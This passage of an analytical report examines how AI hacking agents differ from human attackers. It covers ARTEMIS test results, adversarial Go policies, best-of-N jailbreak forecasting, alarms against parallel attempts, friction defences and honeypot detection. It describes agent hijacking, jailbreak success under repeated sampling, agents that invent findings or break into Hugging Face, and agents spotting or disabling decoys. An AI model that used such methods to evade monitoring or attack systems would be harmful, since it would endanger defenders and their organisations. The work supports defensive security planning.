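The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about as much as a human tester. The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour. At that price, an OC3 attacker's $1 million budget would pay for about 55,000 hours of work. The ten professionals in RAND's definition, working full time for four months, would put in fewer than 7,000 hours in total. So an attacker who uses agents can get far more labour than OC3 implies from the same budget, or the same labour for a fraction of the money.

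Many of ARTEMIS's mistakes came from its difficulty with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a device for operating a computer remotely from a web browser. ARTEMIS found the TinyPilot page, reported some minor configuration errors and moved on. In other cases it reported logging in with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

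But working from the command line helped ARTEMIS elsewhere. Six of the professionals found a flaw in a server's remote management page. An older server had the same flaw, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not open the page, and the professionals gave up. Only the two versions of ARTEMIS broke into the older server, by reaching the page from the command line with an option that skips the security check.

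ARTEMIS would rank in the bottom fifth of this group on the TinyPilot machine and above everyone on the old server. The average of those two percentiles would not describe its chances on either machine.

The professionals were uneven as well. One ranked first for the severity of the flaws they found but ninth for difficulty. The better version of ARTEMIS ranked second for severity and third for difficulty, which makes it look like the more balanced attacker. Most of the professionals found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were found by only one or two people each. Tiers therefore already leave out a good deal about human attackers. ARTEMIS differs because it failed at something most professionals managed and succeeded at something none of them did, so a planner who knows only how professionals perform would get both wrong.

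Lin and colleagues chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, including the one involving TinyPilot, and gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail. It found each flaw at least once, and they conclude that it had trouble recognising where a flaw might be, rather than exploiting it. An operator who gives the agent a well-timed hint could therefore move it up several places.

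The study is a limited guide to real attacks. With only ten people and two runs of ARTEMIS, a few lucky finds could change the ranking. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally block, so the results don't show how well the agents could have avoided detection. The models also date from 2025, and the researchers expected better control of graphical interfaces to remove many of the agents' weaknesses. Because a new model may change an agent's profile overnight, a planner can't assume, as with a human attacker, that its strengths will be roughly the same next month.

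### A superhuman Go player with a blind spot

An agent that fails at TinyPilot could be an immature system whose gaps will close as it improves. The board game Go is a way to test that idea, because programs have played it far better than any human for years. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture each other's groups by surrounding them. KataGo is one of the strongest Go programs.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but human amateurs could easily beat it. Its most effective strategy was to lead KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late, although a competent human player would have noticed the danger. Kellin Pelrine,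 a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversarial program, and the adversarial program beats KataGo. No single scale can rank the three correctly, because whichever is placed highest loses to one of the others. A more detailed set of tiers would have the same problem.

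KataGo's developers then added examples of the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained KataGo against new attackers over repeated rounds, and they built a Go program with a different type of neural network. The defences worked against some of the old attacks, but for each defence the researchers could train a new attacker that won most of its games. The attacker trained against the developers' updated KataGo won 91%. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring.

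The KataGo result is evidence that very high average skill can coexist with a basic gap, and that the gap can survive deliberate attempts to close it. It is weaker evidence about hacking, because the researchers found the blind spot by training a program against KataGo over a very large number of games, and a hospital cannot practise against an intruder's agents in advance. Language models also learn from a much wider range of material than a Go program does. Finally, a blind spot in an attacker only helps a defender who knows about it, and people had played against KataGo for years without noticing this one.

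### The case for a single scale

There is good evidence, however, that an AI model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) examined the scores of 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another. It used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities behind many related scores. A single factor accounted for 85% of the variation between models.

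Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) reached a similar result in *Observational Scaling Laws*. In their set of publicly available models, one dimension captured about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, and three captured nearly all of it. If this holds for the skills that attacks require, a planner could rank AI models, and placing them in tiers would lose little information about their individual skills.

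Other studies have found more than one factor. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, described the results better than one. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found a strong general factor and a smaller second one, which it called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Models that scored high on this second factor were good at acting as agents but relatively weak at mathematics and at interpreting images.

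Even with a strong general factor, the higher-ranked model may not be better at everything. Suppose one factor accounts for 85% of the variation on each of ten tasks, the remainder is independent from task to task, and both follow a bell curve. If two models are picked at random, the chance that one beats the other on all ten tasks is about one in two, compared with 1 in 512 if the skills were unrelated. A defender would not want to rely on those odds. The chance is higher for models that are far apart on the general factor and lower for close rivals. Tiers are therefore safer for comparing this year's best model with one from several years ago than for comparing the leading models of two companies.

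These studies also compare models only with each other. Factor analysis explains differences between models, so a task that every model fails adds nothing to the result, even if people find it easy. All models could share a serious weakness and still fit a single scale. The general factor therefore supports ranking one AI attacker above another, but not placing either between a criminal gang and an intelligence agency. RAND's levels require comparison with humans because they define capability by what a number of human professionals could do.

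An opponent's assigned tier also depends on which tasks are tested. Most benchmarks consist of questions or exercises on a computer, but attacks on an organisation can also happen offline. RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model, including bribery, extortion, placing a spy among job applicants and armed break-ins. An AI agent may equal an OC4 team at finding flaws in software, but it could not get past a guard without hiring someone. Calling it an OC4 attacker would be misleading, but if the target is reachable over the internet, placing it in a lower tier because of the guard would be equally misleading.

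### What a tier can still do

Tiers are still a reasonable way to describe an opponent's resources, even when its skills don't fit them, because an attacker with $10 million can fund anything that one with $10,000 can. A planner can work out how much computing each of RAND's budgets would buy and ignore the number of people listed with it.

Tiers also help to describe the person or organisation behind an AI attacker. A state agency can obtain better models, pay for more instances and add human specialists where the agents are weak. But the operator's skill may be a weaker indicator of the threat than it used to be. Among the accounts it banned, Anthropic found only a weak link between a user's assessed skill and the risk they posed. The Defense Science Board anticipated a similar problem in 2013, noting that states may use criminal groups as proxies and so give them access to techniques from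 a higher tier. An AI model that anyone can rent or download could give many more people such access.

RAND's report contains a partial solution in how it handles OC3, a level that includes both criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. A gang has better tools, but an employee already has a login, so neither matches the other at everything. RAND therefore assesses each method of attack separately. For each level, its experts rated the feasibility of all 38 methods from one to five, based on whichever member of the level is best at that method. The recommended defences for OC3 cover everything either kind of attacker could do.

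In effect, this replaces the real attackers with an imaginary one who has the best skill of each. In the hospital example, that attacker would have Colin's persuasiveness and stealth and the agent's technical skills. A defence that stops this attacker on every route will also stop Colin, the agent, and the two working together. The method is safe but can be expensive. If an agent matches an OC5 team at only one task, a planner who rates the whole agent OC5 would also have to defend against spies and military raids.

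A simpler option is to keep the ratings for individual methods and leave out the overall level. The hospital could give an agent a five for exploiting unpatched software and a one for entering the building, and spend its money accordingly. Zhang partly does this by rating attackers separately on six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These ratings would separate CyberStrikeAI's large workforce from its simple techniques, but not ARTEMIS's success with the old server from its failure with TinyPilot, because both come under technical sophistication.

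Organisations still need simple labels for some decisions, such as the thresholds in AI developers' safety policies. A tier can serve as a first estimate if the planner then checks it against each route. RAND's ratings are also limited to the chance that a single operation succeeds, which matters for AI attackers. RAND notes that if many attempts are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds will be higher.

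## How do thousands of parallel attempts change the odds?

In the hospital test, the testers tried old passwords on 60 of the 3,000 accounts. Suppose exactly one employee still uses a password from an old leak. The testers had a 2% chance of picking that account, but an agent that tries all 3,000 is certain to find it. The agent needs a larger attempt budget than the testers, but no more skill. An attempt budget is the number of tries, or the amount of computing, that an attacker can use against a target.

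### The chance of at least one success

Most attacks are less predictable than working through a list. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and no try affects any other. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so N tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − p)ᴺ**

If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2% with 20 attempts, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000. A defence that looks almost perfect against a small human team can be nearly useless against agents that can make 5,000 attempts.

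The expected number of successes is N × p. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this product to estimate how many unsafe answers a language model will give at a given volume of use. With 1,000 tries at p = 0.001, the expected number is one, but the attacker still has a 37% chance of failing every time, because the average includes attackers who succeed several times.

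### What a clean test proves

Testers have to estimate p from their results. An attack that works 14% of the time will fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. So a red team that fails 20 times in a row can rule out only values of p above about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker with 1,000 tries would be practically certain to succeed even if p were much lower than that.

If a red team makes n attempts without a success, it can be 95% confident that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is at most roughly 3/n. The team therefore needs about 3,000 attempts without a success to show that p is no higher than 0.001, and an attacker with 1,000 attempts could still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that this attacker's chance is below 5%, the red team would need about 58,000 attempts without a success, which is 58 times as many as the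 attacker has.

### When some targets are harder than others

The formula gives wrong answers if p is an average over targets that differ. Suppose one hospital in ten has a flaw that agents find on 1% of tries, and the others have no flaw they can find. The average p is still 0.001, so the formula predicts that agents making 1,000 tries at each hospital will break into 63% of them. They would actually break into almost all of the hospitals with the flaw, or about 10% of the total.

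Experiments with language models show the same effect. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let models try the same problems up to 10,000 times. One model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one try each and 56% with 250 tries, with automatic tests checking each repair. If the bugs had all been equally hard, the model should have fixed 97% of them within 20 tries. Gains varied by model. On a set of programming contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one try and 7.1% with 10,000, while every model in the Pythia family stayed at zero.

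The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found a similar pattern when it tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one try and 80% with 25. If every task had had the same 57% chance of success on each try, the rate after 25 tries would have been almost 100%.

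Brown and colleagues noticed that success rates often followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in tries cuts the share of unsolved problems by roughly the same factor. This was puzzling because the chance of failing a single problem on every try shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. That chance is (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the chance of success on each try and N is the number of tries. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference by the number of problems with a tiny p. The easy problems are solved early, and after that the average depends on a shrinking group of very hard ones.

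For example, if a large set of targets has values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unbroken after N tries is the average of (1 − p)ᴺ, which is 1/(N + 1). That is 10% after 9 tries, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. If every target had p = 0.5 instead, fewer than 0.2% would be unbroken after 9 tries.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law appears only if the number of very hard problems follows a power law near p = 0. They also confirmed on maths problems and jailbreaks (requests worded to get round a model's refusals) that each problem follows the exponential formula. Llama 3 8B eventually complied with every request, and the overall failure rate of attacks on it fell faster than a power law. Even if the average risk rises slowly, the risk to a particular hospital may therefore rise much faster.

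### Blind spots shared by copies

A target can have a p of almost zero because every copy of a model misses the same thing. The copies have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so they have the same knowledge and gaps. Their wording and sometimes their plans differ by chance. But if a model tends to dismiss a page like the TinyPilot login, which ARTEMIS found and then ignored, most of its copies will dismiss it too.

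*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured how much the errors of copies of the same model overlap. It used 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. For any one question, the copies' errors scattered independently around the model's typical error on that question. But this typical error was usually large compared with the scatter, and across questions the errors of two copies had a correlation of 0.906.

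A standard formula converts such a correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent estimates:

**N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)**

For 30 copies, the result is about 1.1. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. When the copies discussed their answers for three rounds, they disagreed 93% less but were hardly more accurate. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had more to gain from sharing messages, which contained passwords and results other agents had not seen.

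Thirty copies of an attacker can be worth more than 1.1 tries, because an intruder needs only one try to work and can usually tell when it does. An average, by contrast, is good only if most of the answers are. The variation among the copies adds little to an average, but it may include the one unusual idea that succeeds.

Many attempts help far more when someone can check every answer than when they have to take a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when the 15 models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. An attacker guessing passwords can check each one on the login page, but has no equally quick way to tell whether a stolen document is valuable. Brown and colleagues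 found the same gap on maths problems. Between 100 and 10,000 tries, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the best method of picking an answer improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

A red team can include shared blind spots in the formula. If b is the share of targets on which an approach never works, and q is the chance per try on the rest, then the share broken after N tries is:

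**(1 − b) × (1 − (1 − q)ᴺ)**

The result can't exceed 1 − b, however large N becomes. In the ten-hospital example, b is 0.9 and q is 0.01.

An attacker can reduce b somewhat by using different models, but the models' errors were still correlated at 0.591 in Fortuna and Bertalanič's data. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems. The correlations between pairs of models gave an estimate of only 2.3%. The 5.2% comes from 17 problems, so the true figure could be from 3% to 8%. Still, Chen also proved that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all the models fail together, so a red team has to measure this directly.

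Changing the scaffold can also help, and so can advice from a person, as GPT-5's results in the university test by Lin and colleagues showed. A good hint from one person may help an attacker more than running another thousand copies of the model.

### Alarms

A failed try can also alert the defenders. Suppose each try has a 0.001 probability of succeeding and a 0.01 probability of raising an alarm that makes the defenders stop the whole attack. Otherwise, the attacker tries again. If W is the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding, then W = 0.001 + 0.989 × W, so W = 0.001/0.011, or about 9%. In general, the attacker's chance is s/(s + a), where s is the chance of success per try and a is the chance per try of an alarm that stops the attack.

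| Tries available | Chance of success without alarms | Chance of success with alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 9% |

The alarm barely affects an attacker who makes 20 tries, but it is the main protection against one who makes thousands. A red team that makes 20 tries has an 82% chance of never setting it off, and could easily conclude that the monitoring is worthless when it would stop most large attacks.

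The 9% chance holds only if the alarm ends the attack at once. At the hospital, where nobody read the alarm, the monitoring offered no protection. If the defenders only block one account and the attacker can open another, each new account brings another 9% chance, and ten accounts together give a 61% chance of success. The chance for a single account also rises, from 9% to 18%, if the agents can make 100 more tries before the defenders react. Many instances working in parallel could make those tries within minutes.

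### Saving progress between steps

Real attacks have several steps, and the number of tries an attacker needs depends heavily on whether a failure sends them back to the beginning. Suppose an attack has five steps and each try at a step succeeds one time in ten. An attacker who has to start again after every failure has a 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, chance of getting through all five steps in a row, and needs about 111,000 tries at individual steps on average. An attacker who can retry just the failed step needs an average of ten tries per step, or 50 in total.

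The difference is just as large with alarms. If each try has a 1% chance of setting off an effective alarm, the attacker who starts over succeeds about 0.09% of the time. The attacker who saves progress has a 91% chance of completing each step before an alarm, and so a 62% chance of completing all five.

A defender can still stop such an attacker by completely blocking any one stage of the kill chain. But if the block works only nine times out of ten, an agent that keeps its foothold can retry that stage. The agents at OpenAI stored such gains on the package server. Defenders can remove these gains, for example by changing the passwords or rebuilding an infected machine, which forces the attacker to repeat the earlier steps.

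Tests on cyber ranges often start each run from the beginning. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) describes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps. If a real attacker could start new instances from the points where failed attempts stopped, the success rate would probably be higher than three in ten.

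### One target, many targets, or one shared job

N depends on more than the number of instances an attacker runs. If 1,000 agents each make one try at the same hospital, N is 1,000 and p is the chance that a single try succeeds against that hospital. In the example where one hospital in ten has a flaw, the agents will almost certainly break in if this hospital has the flaw and will certainly fail if it doesn't.

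Suppose instead that the agents try 1,000 different hospitals once each. Each hospital faces a risk of only 0.1% on average, but the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one victim. Criminals who don't care whom they rob can move on from targets that resist.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) bases its threat model on such an attacker, who wants the largest total profit from many victims. If each try costs c, succeeds with probability p and brings in V when it succeeds, an attack makes money on average whenever p is greater than c/V. Suppose a successful break-in is worth $50,000 to Colin's gang. If its members put $2,000 of work into each try, they need to succeed at least 4% of the time. If an agent makes each try in one hour for $18, the cost of the cheaper version of ARTEMIS, one success in about 2,800 tries is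 enough.

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that failures and invented findings barely hinder such an attacker. This is true if a failed attempt costs only the $18 of computing. But it may also reveal the attacker's tools to other victims or lead an AI developer to close the attacker's account.

Agents may also divide a single attack among themselves, as CyberStrikeAI's 44 agents did. This makes the attack faster, but it is still one attempt. If all 44 agents must succeed at their parts and each does so 99% of the time, the attack succeeds only 64% of the time. Adding agents then makes failure more likely, unless some of them check or repeat the others' work.

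### Predicting a large attack from a small test

Few red teams can run thousands of attempts, so researchers have tried to predict the results of many attempts from a small test. Most of this work is about jailbreaks. The simplest method is to estimate p separately for each harmful request and put it into the formula. This tends to underestimate the chance of success, because a request that never worked in the small test gets an estimate of zero, although its real p may be one in 500.

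In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the error in predicting the success rate after 1,000 tries from 100 tries per request. They used three jailbreaking methods on two models, with 159 harmful requests. The simple prediction method was off by 12.04 percentage points on average, and their own by 1.66.

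Their method starts from the assumption that the values of p follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1. The shape of the curve near zero depends on a number α, which is small if many requests are very resistant. If a share F of the requests is still unbroken after n tries, the predicted share after N tries is:

**F × (n/N)ᵅ**

For example, if 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 16% should be unbroken after 1,000. Feng and colleagues also used the method in reverse, to predict how many tries an attacker would need to succeed on 95% of requests. In one case they predicted 466 tries and the true number was 484, but in another they predicted 382 and it was 320.

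The best method for one try may not be the best for many. One method, which randomly changes letters and capitalization in the request, did worse than a specially trained attack model on the first try against GPT-4.1-mini but had overtaken it by the 15th. A red team that chooses its method after a few tries may therefore test with the wrong one.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already used a beta distribution in a similar way. They showed that an older method, which extends a straight line through the early results, could predict success rates above 100%. They also reduced the number of tries needed by using most of them on the problems with the fewest successes so far, since easy problems give little information about what happens after 1,000 tries. They had 10,000 recorded tries per problem, so they could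 not check their predictions for chances below one in 10,000.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast rarer events using only the requests in a sample that were most likely to produce a harmful answer. They generated many different requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances and estimated each request's probability of producing a harmful answer. If p is the highest probability among n requests, then −log(−log p) rises roughly in a straight line with log n. They fitted the line to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to larger n. From 900 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

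Another approach, called importance sampling, is to make the rare event more common and then correct the estimate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, they could estimate chances of around one in 10,000. Chances this small matter when a request can be repeated many times. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 requests when each was asked once, but to 74% of them at least once when each was asked 10,000 times.

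*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also uses importance sampling, and covers failures as rare as one in a billion. Ordinary testing would need about three billion tries without a failure to rule these out.

A red team can't directly apply these methods to a hospital. The beta method needs many targets to estimate how p varies, and the hospital is only one. Importance sampling requires testers to alter the model and read its probabilities, which they can do with an open-weight model but usually not with a commercial one. None of the methods accounts for attackers who learn from their failures, and CAISI's results suggest that this is a large omission. When its testers and their British colleagues designed new attacks specifically for the model being tested, the success rate rose from 11% to 81%, far more than the gain from repeating an attack 25 times. NIST recommends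 competitions among human red teamers as one way to keep security tests up to date with new attacks.

The direction of an error also matters, because a hospital may leave a vulnerability unfixed if the forecast is too low. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

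### What a red team should report

A red team should report how many attempts it made, how independent they were, what resources each one used, and how many successes it would expect from a larger number of attempts, with the likely error. It also has to define success. In the stress tests described in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference*, one model produced gibberish 6.10% of the time, while another produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time. The expected number of successes depends on whether gibberish, failure to refuse, or both count.

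Suppose the hospital's testers let an agent attack a copy of the scanners' maintenance program 300 times, and it gets in three times. Their report might contain the following:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Definition of success | The agent runs its own command on the scanner |
| Attempts | 300, with 3 successes; p is about 1% (95% interval: 0.2% to 2.9%) |
| Independence | One model and one scaffold; each try began from a clean copy, without notes from earlier tries; all three successes used the same flaw |
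| Cost per attempt | One hour of computing, $18 |
| Forecast for 100 attempts | 63% chance of at least one success (95% interval: 19% to 95%), at a cost of $1,800 |
| Left out | Alarms, other models, and attackers who learn from failed tries |

Colin's gang can spend a few thousand dollars on each target, so it could afford the 100 tries. The forecast is too imprecise for the hospital to know whether such an attack would probably fail or almost certainly succeed. If the testers succeeded in 30 of 3,000 tries, the interval would narrow to 49%–76%, but the computing would cost $54,000. The hospital would do better to fix the flaw behind all three successes and spend the money on testing again.

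## Which defences rely on attackers being human?

At the hospital, the testers skipped the scanners' maintenance program because learning it would have taken weeks. The program's obscurity was a friction defence, which makes an attack tedious, slow or expensive but not impossible. A hard barrier stops anyone who lacks a particular thing, such as a key, no matter how long they work.

### Hard barriers and friction

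A good cryptographic key is a hard barrier. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker who tested a trillion of them every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. A thousand times as many computers would bring that down to 10¹⁶ years.

Friction defences rely on attackers giving up on tedious work, so they offer little protection against an AI that can run many copies of itself. An administrator may move a login page to an unusual address, but an intruder can find it by trying a few thousand likely ones. A stolen email archive may contain a password somewhere in 100,000 messages. A person reading one message a minute would need 42 working weeks to read them all, and most thieves would give up long before that. A hundred instances of an AI model reading at the same speed would finish in 17 hours.

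Having agents read the archive at that speed would still cost about $30,000 at $18 an hour, the price of the cheaper version of ARTEMIS. That is more than Colin's gang spends on a target. If each instance read a message every second, the cost would fall to $500. A planner can therefore estimate how much a friction defence would cost an attacker, but has to recalculate as models get faster and cheaper.

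Anthropic's April 2026 post *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* suggests re-examining defences that "make exploitation tedious, rather than impossible", because models working at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. Mythos Preview wrote exploits in hours that expert penetration testers said would have taken them weeks. In an attack on the operating system FreeBSD, its code was more than 1,000 bytes long but the flaw left room for only 200, so the model split the code across six requests. It also needed a number with about 4.3 billion possible values, which it worked out from information the server gave away rather than guessing.

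Anthropic names W^X and KASLR as defences that it still considers hard barriers. W^X stops a program from running code in any part of memory that it can also write to. KASLR puts the core of the operating system at a random place in memory, so an intruder who can overwrite memory doesn't know where to aim. But in one attack on Linux, Mythos Preview got past KASLR by using a second flaw that revealed the location. KASLR is a hard barrier only in the sense that an attacker needs another flaw to get round it, and an agent that doesn't tire of searching is more likely to find one.

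Layered defences can still work. Mythos Preview found several flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger over the internet, but it could not turn any of them into a working attack, even after several thousand scans of the code. Its successful attacks on Linux all started from an ordinary user's account on the machine.

### Pace

Many organisations rely on a person to read alerts and decide what to do. If an analyst gets to an alert after four hours, that delay is about 1% of a two-week attack but 40% of a ten-hour one, like the ransomware attack that Unit 42 investigated. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) warns that defenders must now respond to attacks that advance as fast as a language model can produce text.

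An automatic response can be much faster. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) connected a decoy server to a system that blocks individual users. When an attacker logged in to the decoy, the system refused the attacker's next request for data within about 0.3 seconds, even though it carried a valid password. Another user on the same system completed all 100 requests. This was a single run on a small test network, and locking out a doctor by mistake would be a bigger concern in a busy hospital.

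### Patience

Some defences rely on a long record of good behaviour as evidence of honesty. For example, the volunteers who maintain free software may give a contributor more access after two years of useful work. Few people would spend two years earning trust to plant one flaw, and someone who did could keep up only a few false identities at once.

An agent that worked one hour a week for two years at $18 an hour would cost less than $1,900, and a hundred such contributors would cost less than $190,000. These sums leave out the risk of exposure. An agent that sometimes invents findings, as those in the GTG-1002 campaign did, could be exposed over two years. But the attacker would still gain access even if only a few of the hundred went undetected.

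Patience also affects attribution, which means finding out who is behind an attack. Investigators sometimes infer a group's time zone from its working hours and its country from the holidays it takes. Agents can work through the night, and those that broke into Hugging Face were busiest on a Saturday. The method may still work if a person has to approve some steps, as in the GTG-1002 campaign, because the approvals would follow that person's working day.

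*Say Shibboleth* (2026) explores another clue, which model and scaffold are behind an attack, and notes that two recent decoy systems do not try to identify either. Even a correct identification would lead only to a product that thousands of people may use, though the product's developer could then search its customers' accounts.

### Fear

The threat of arrest still deters the person running the agents. Colin may avoid attacking hospitals in countries whose police cooperate with his own, if he expects them to trace the attack to him.

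But agents do weaken the threat of punishment. A criminal who uses agents instead of accomplices has nobody who might be caught and inform on them. Arresting a skilled hacker also makes that person's skills unavailable to other criminals, who can keep using a scaffold after its author has stopped. ARTEX's author withdrew the open-source attack tool in October 2026 after criminals and spies had used it. But anyone who had already downloaded it could still run it, as Roh, Ryu and colleagues did for their research in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026). Threatening agents cannot prevent an accident like the one at Hugging Face, although the prospect of liability may make their developer more careful.

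### How decoys affect human attackers

Defenders have long used decoys to slow down and detect intruders. A honeypot is a fake system, and a honeytoken is a fake item such as a password. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use either, so any use suggests an intruder.

The Tularosa study tested decoys on 130 professional red teamers. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told participants to expect deception. According to *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), participants who had only heard that there might be deception made less progress and put in more effort, even when they could not reliably pick out the decoys. If people react this way, a defender benefits just from announcing that the network contains traps.

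IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has a programme called ReSCIND that looks for ways to use attackers' cognitive biases against them. A defender might, for instance, let an intruder make slow progress on a worthless server, hoping the time already spent will keep them there. This would exploit the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue something because of what one has already put into it.

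GAMBiT, a project with a similar aim, studies human red teamers on a cyber range. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) presents recordings of their actions together with their survey answers. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) describes software that infers from an attacker's behaviour which of five biases the attacker may have: loss aversion (the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains), base rate neglect, confirmation bias, the sunk cost fallacy or availability bias. *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (2025) takes another approach, using a language model to look for loss aversion in human attackers' notes.

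All of this evidence comes from people. An AI agent might show the same biases because it learned from human writing, or it might behave similarly for another reason. OpenAI had trained the main model in the Hugging Face incident to persist, so it might have kept working on a worthless server even without the sunk cost fallacy. But an operator can replace a stuck agent with a new instance, which has spent no time on the server and has no record of the earlier work unless the scaffold passes on the old agent's notes.

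### Do AI models take the same bait?

The most direct comparison between people and AI models uses a questionnaire called Honeyquest. Participants see file listings, web traffic and similar material, and mark the lines they would attack and the lines that look like traps. In the original study, the 47 participants were about 22% less likely to identify a real weakness when the material also contained a decoy.

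In *Hacking the Hackers*, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) gave 174 such questions to 21 AI models. The models fell for the decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for people. They were also better at finding real weaknesses, with 77.6% correct compared with 44% for people. The decoys did not distract the models from real targets to a statistically significant degree.

Models usually attacked traps even when they suspected them. When a model's written reasoning identified something as a possible trap, the model still attacked it 73.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 voiced suspicion of 98% of the traps and attacked 73% of all traps, while Llama 4 Maverick voiced suspicion of only 10% and attacked 68%. Newer models from the same developer attacked traps somewhat less often. The rate fell from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77% for Opus 4.7 and 73% for Opus 4.8, and from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72%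 for GPT-5.5.

Prinos and colleagues, who work for the security company Horizon3.ai, conclude that decoys are now better for detecting attackers than for misdirecting them. They attribute the lack of distraction to an agent's ability to pursue the bait and the real target in parallel, but the questionnaire did not test this. The security blogger hrbrmstr points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (2026) that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. Marking a suspicious line also has no consequences in a questionnaire, whereas touching a decoy in a real network can end the attack.

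The security company Tracebit ran a test closer to real hacking, repeating the Tularosa study with AI attackers. According to hrbrmstr, telling the attackers about possible decoys sharply reduced their success, with a large effect for Claude Opus 4.7. So a warning may slow down AI attackers as it does people, even though suspicion made little difference in the questionnaire.

Telling an AI attacker what honeypots look like helps it detect them. Cordeiro and colleagues built an AI testing tool, Rouxii, and ran it with three open-weight models against networks that contained three well-known honeypots. They compared two versions of the tool that differed only in their prompts. With the ordinary prompt, the agents identified 19% of the honeypots, and with a list of the honeypots' telltale signs, they identified 97%. They mistook the one real service for a honeypot only 0.7% of the time.

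Both versions collected nearly the same evidence, so the models had found the signs but failed to interpret them. Perhaps a vague warning makes an attacker doubt even the real targets, while a list of signs lets it ignore the decoys and continue the attack. Cordeiro and colleagues also found that an attacker who recognises one of these honeypots may be able to disable it or make it report false information.

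### Traps made for machines

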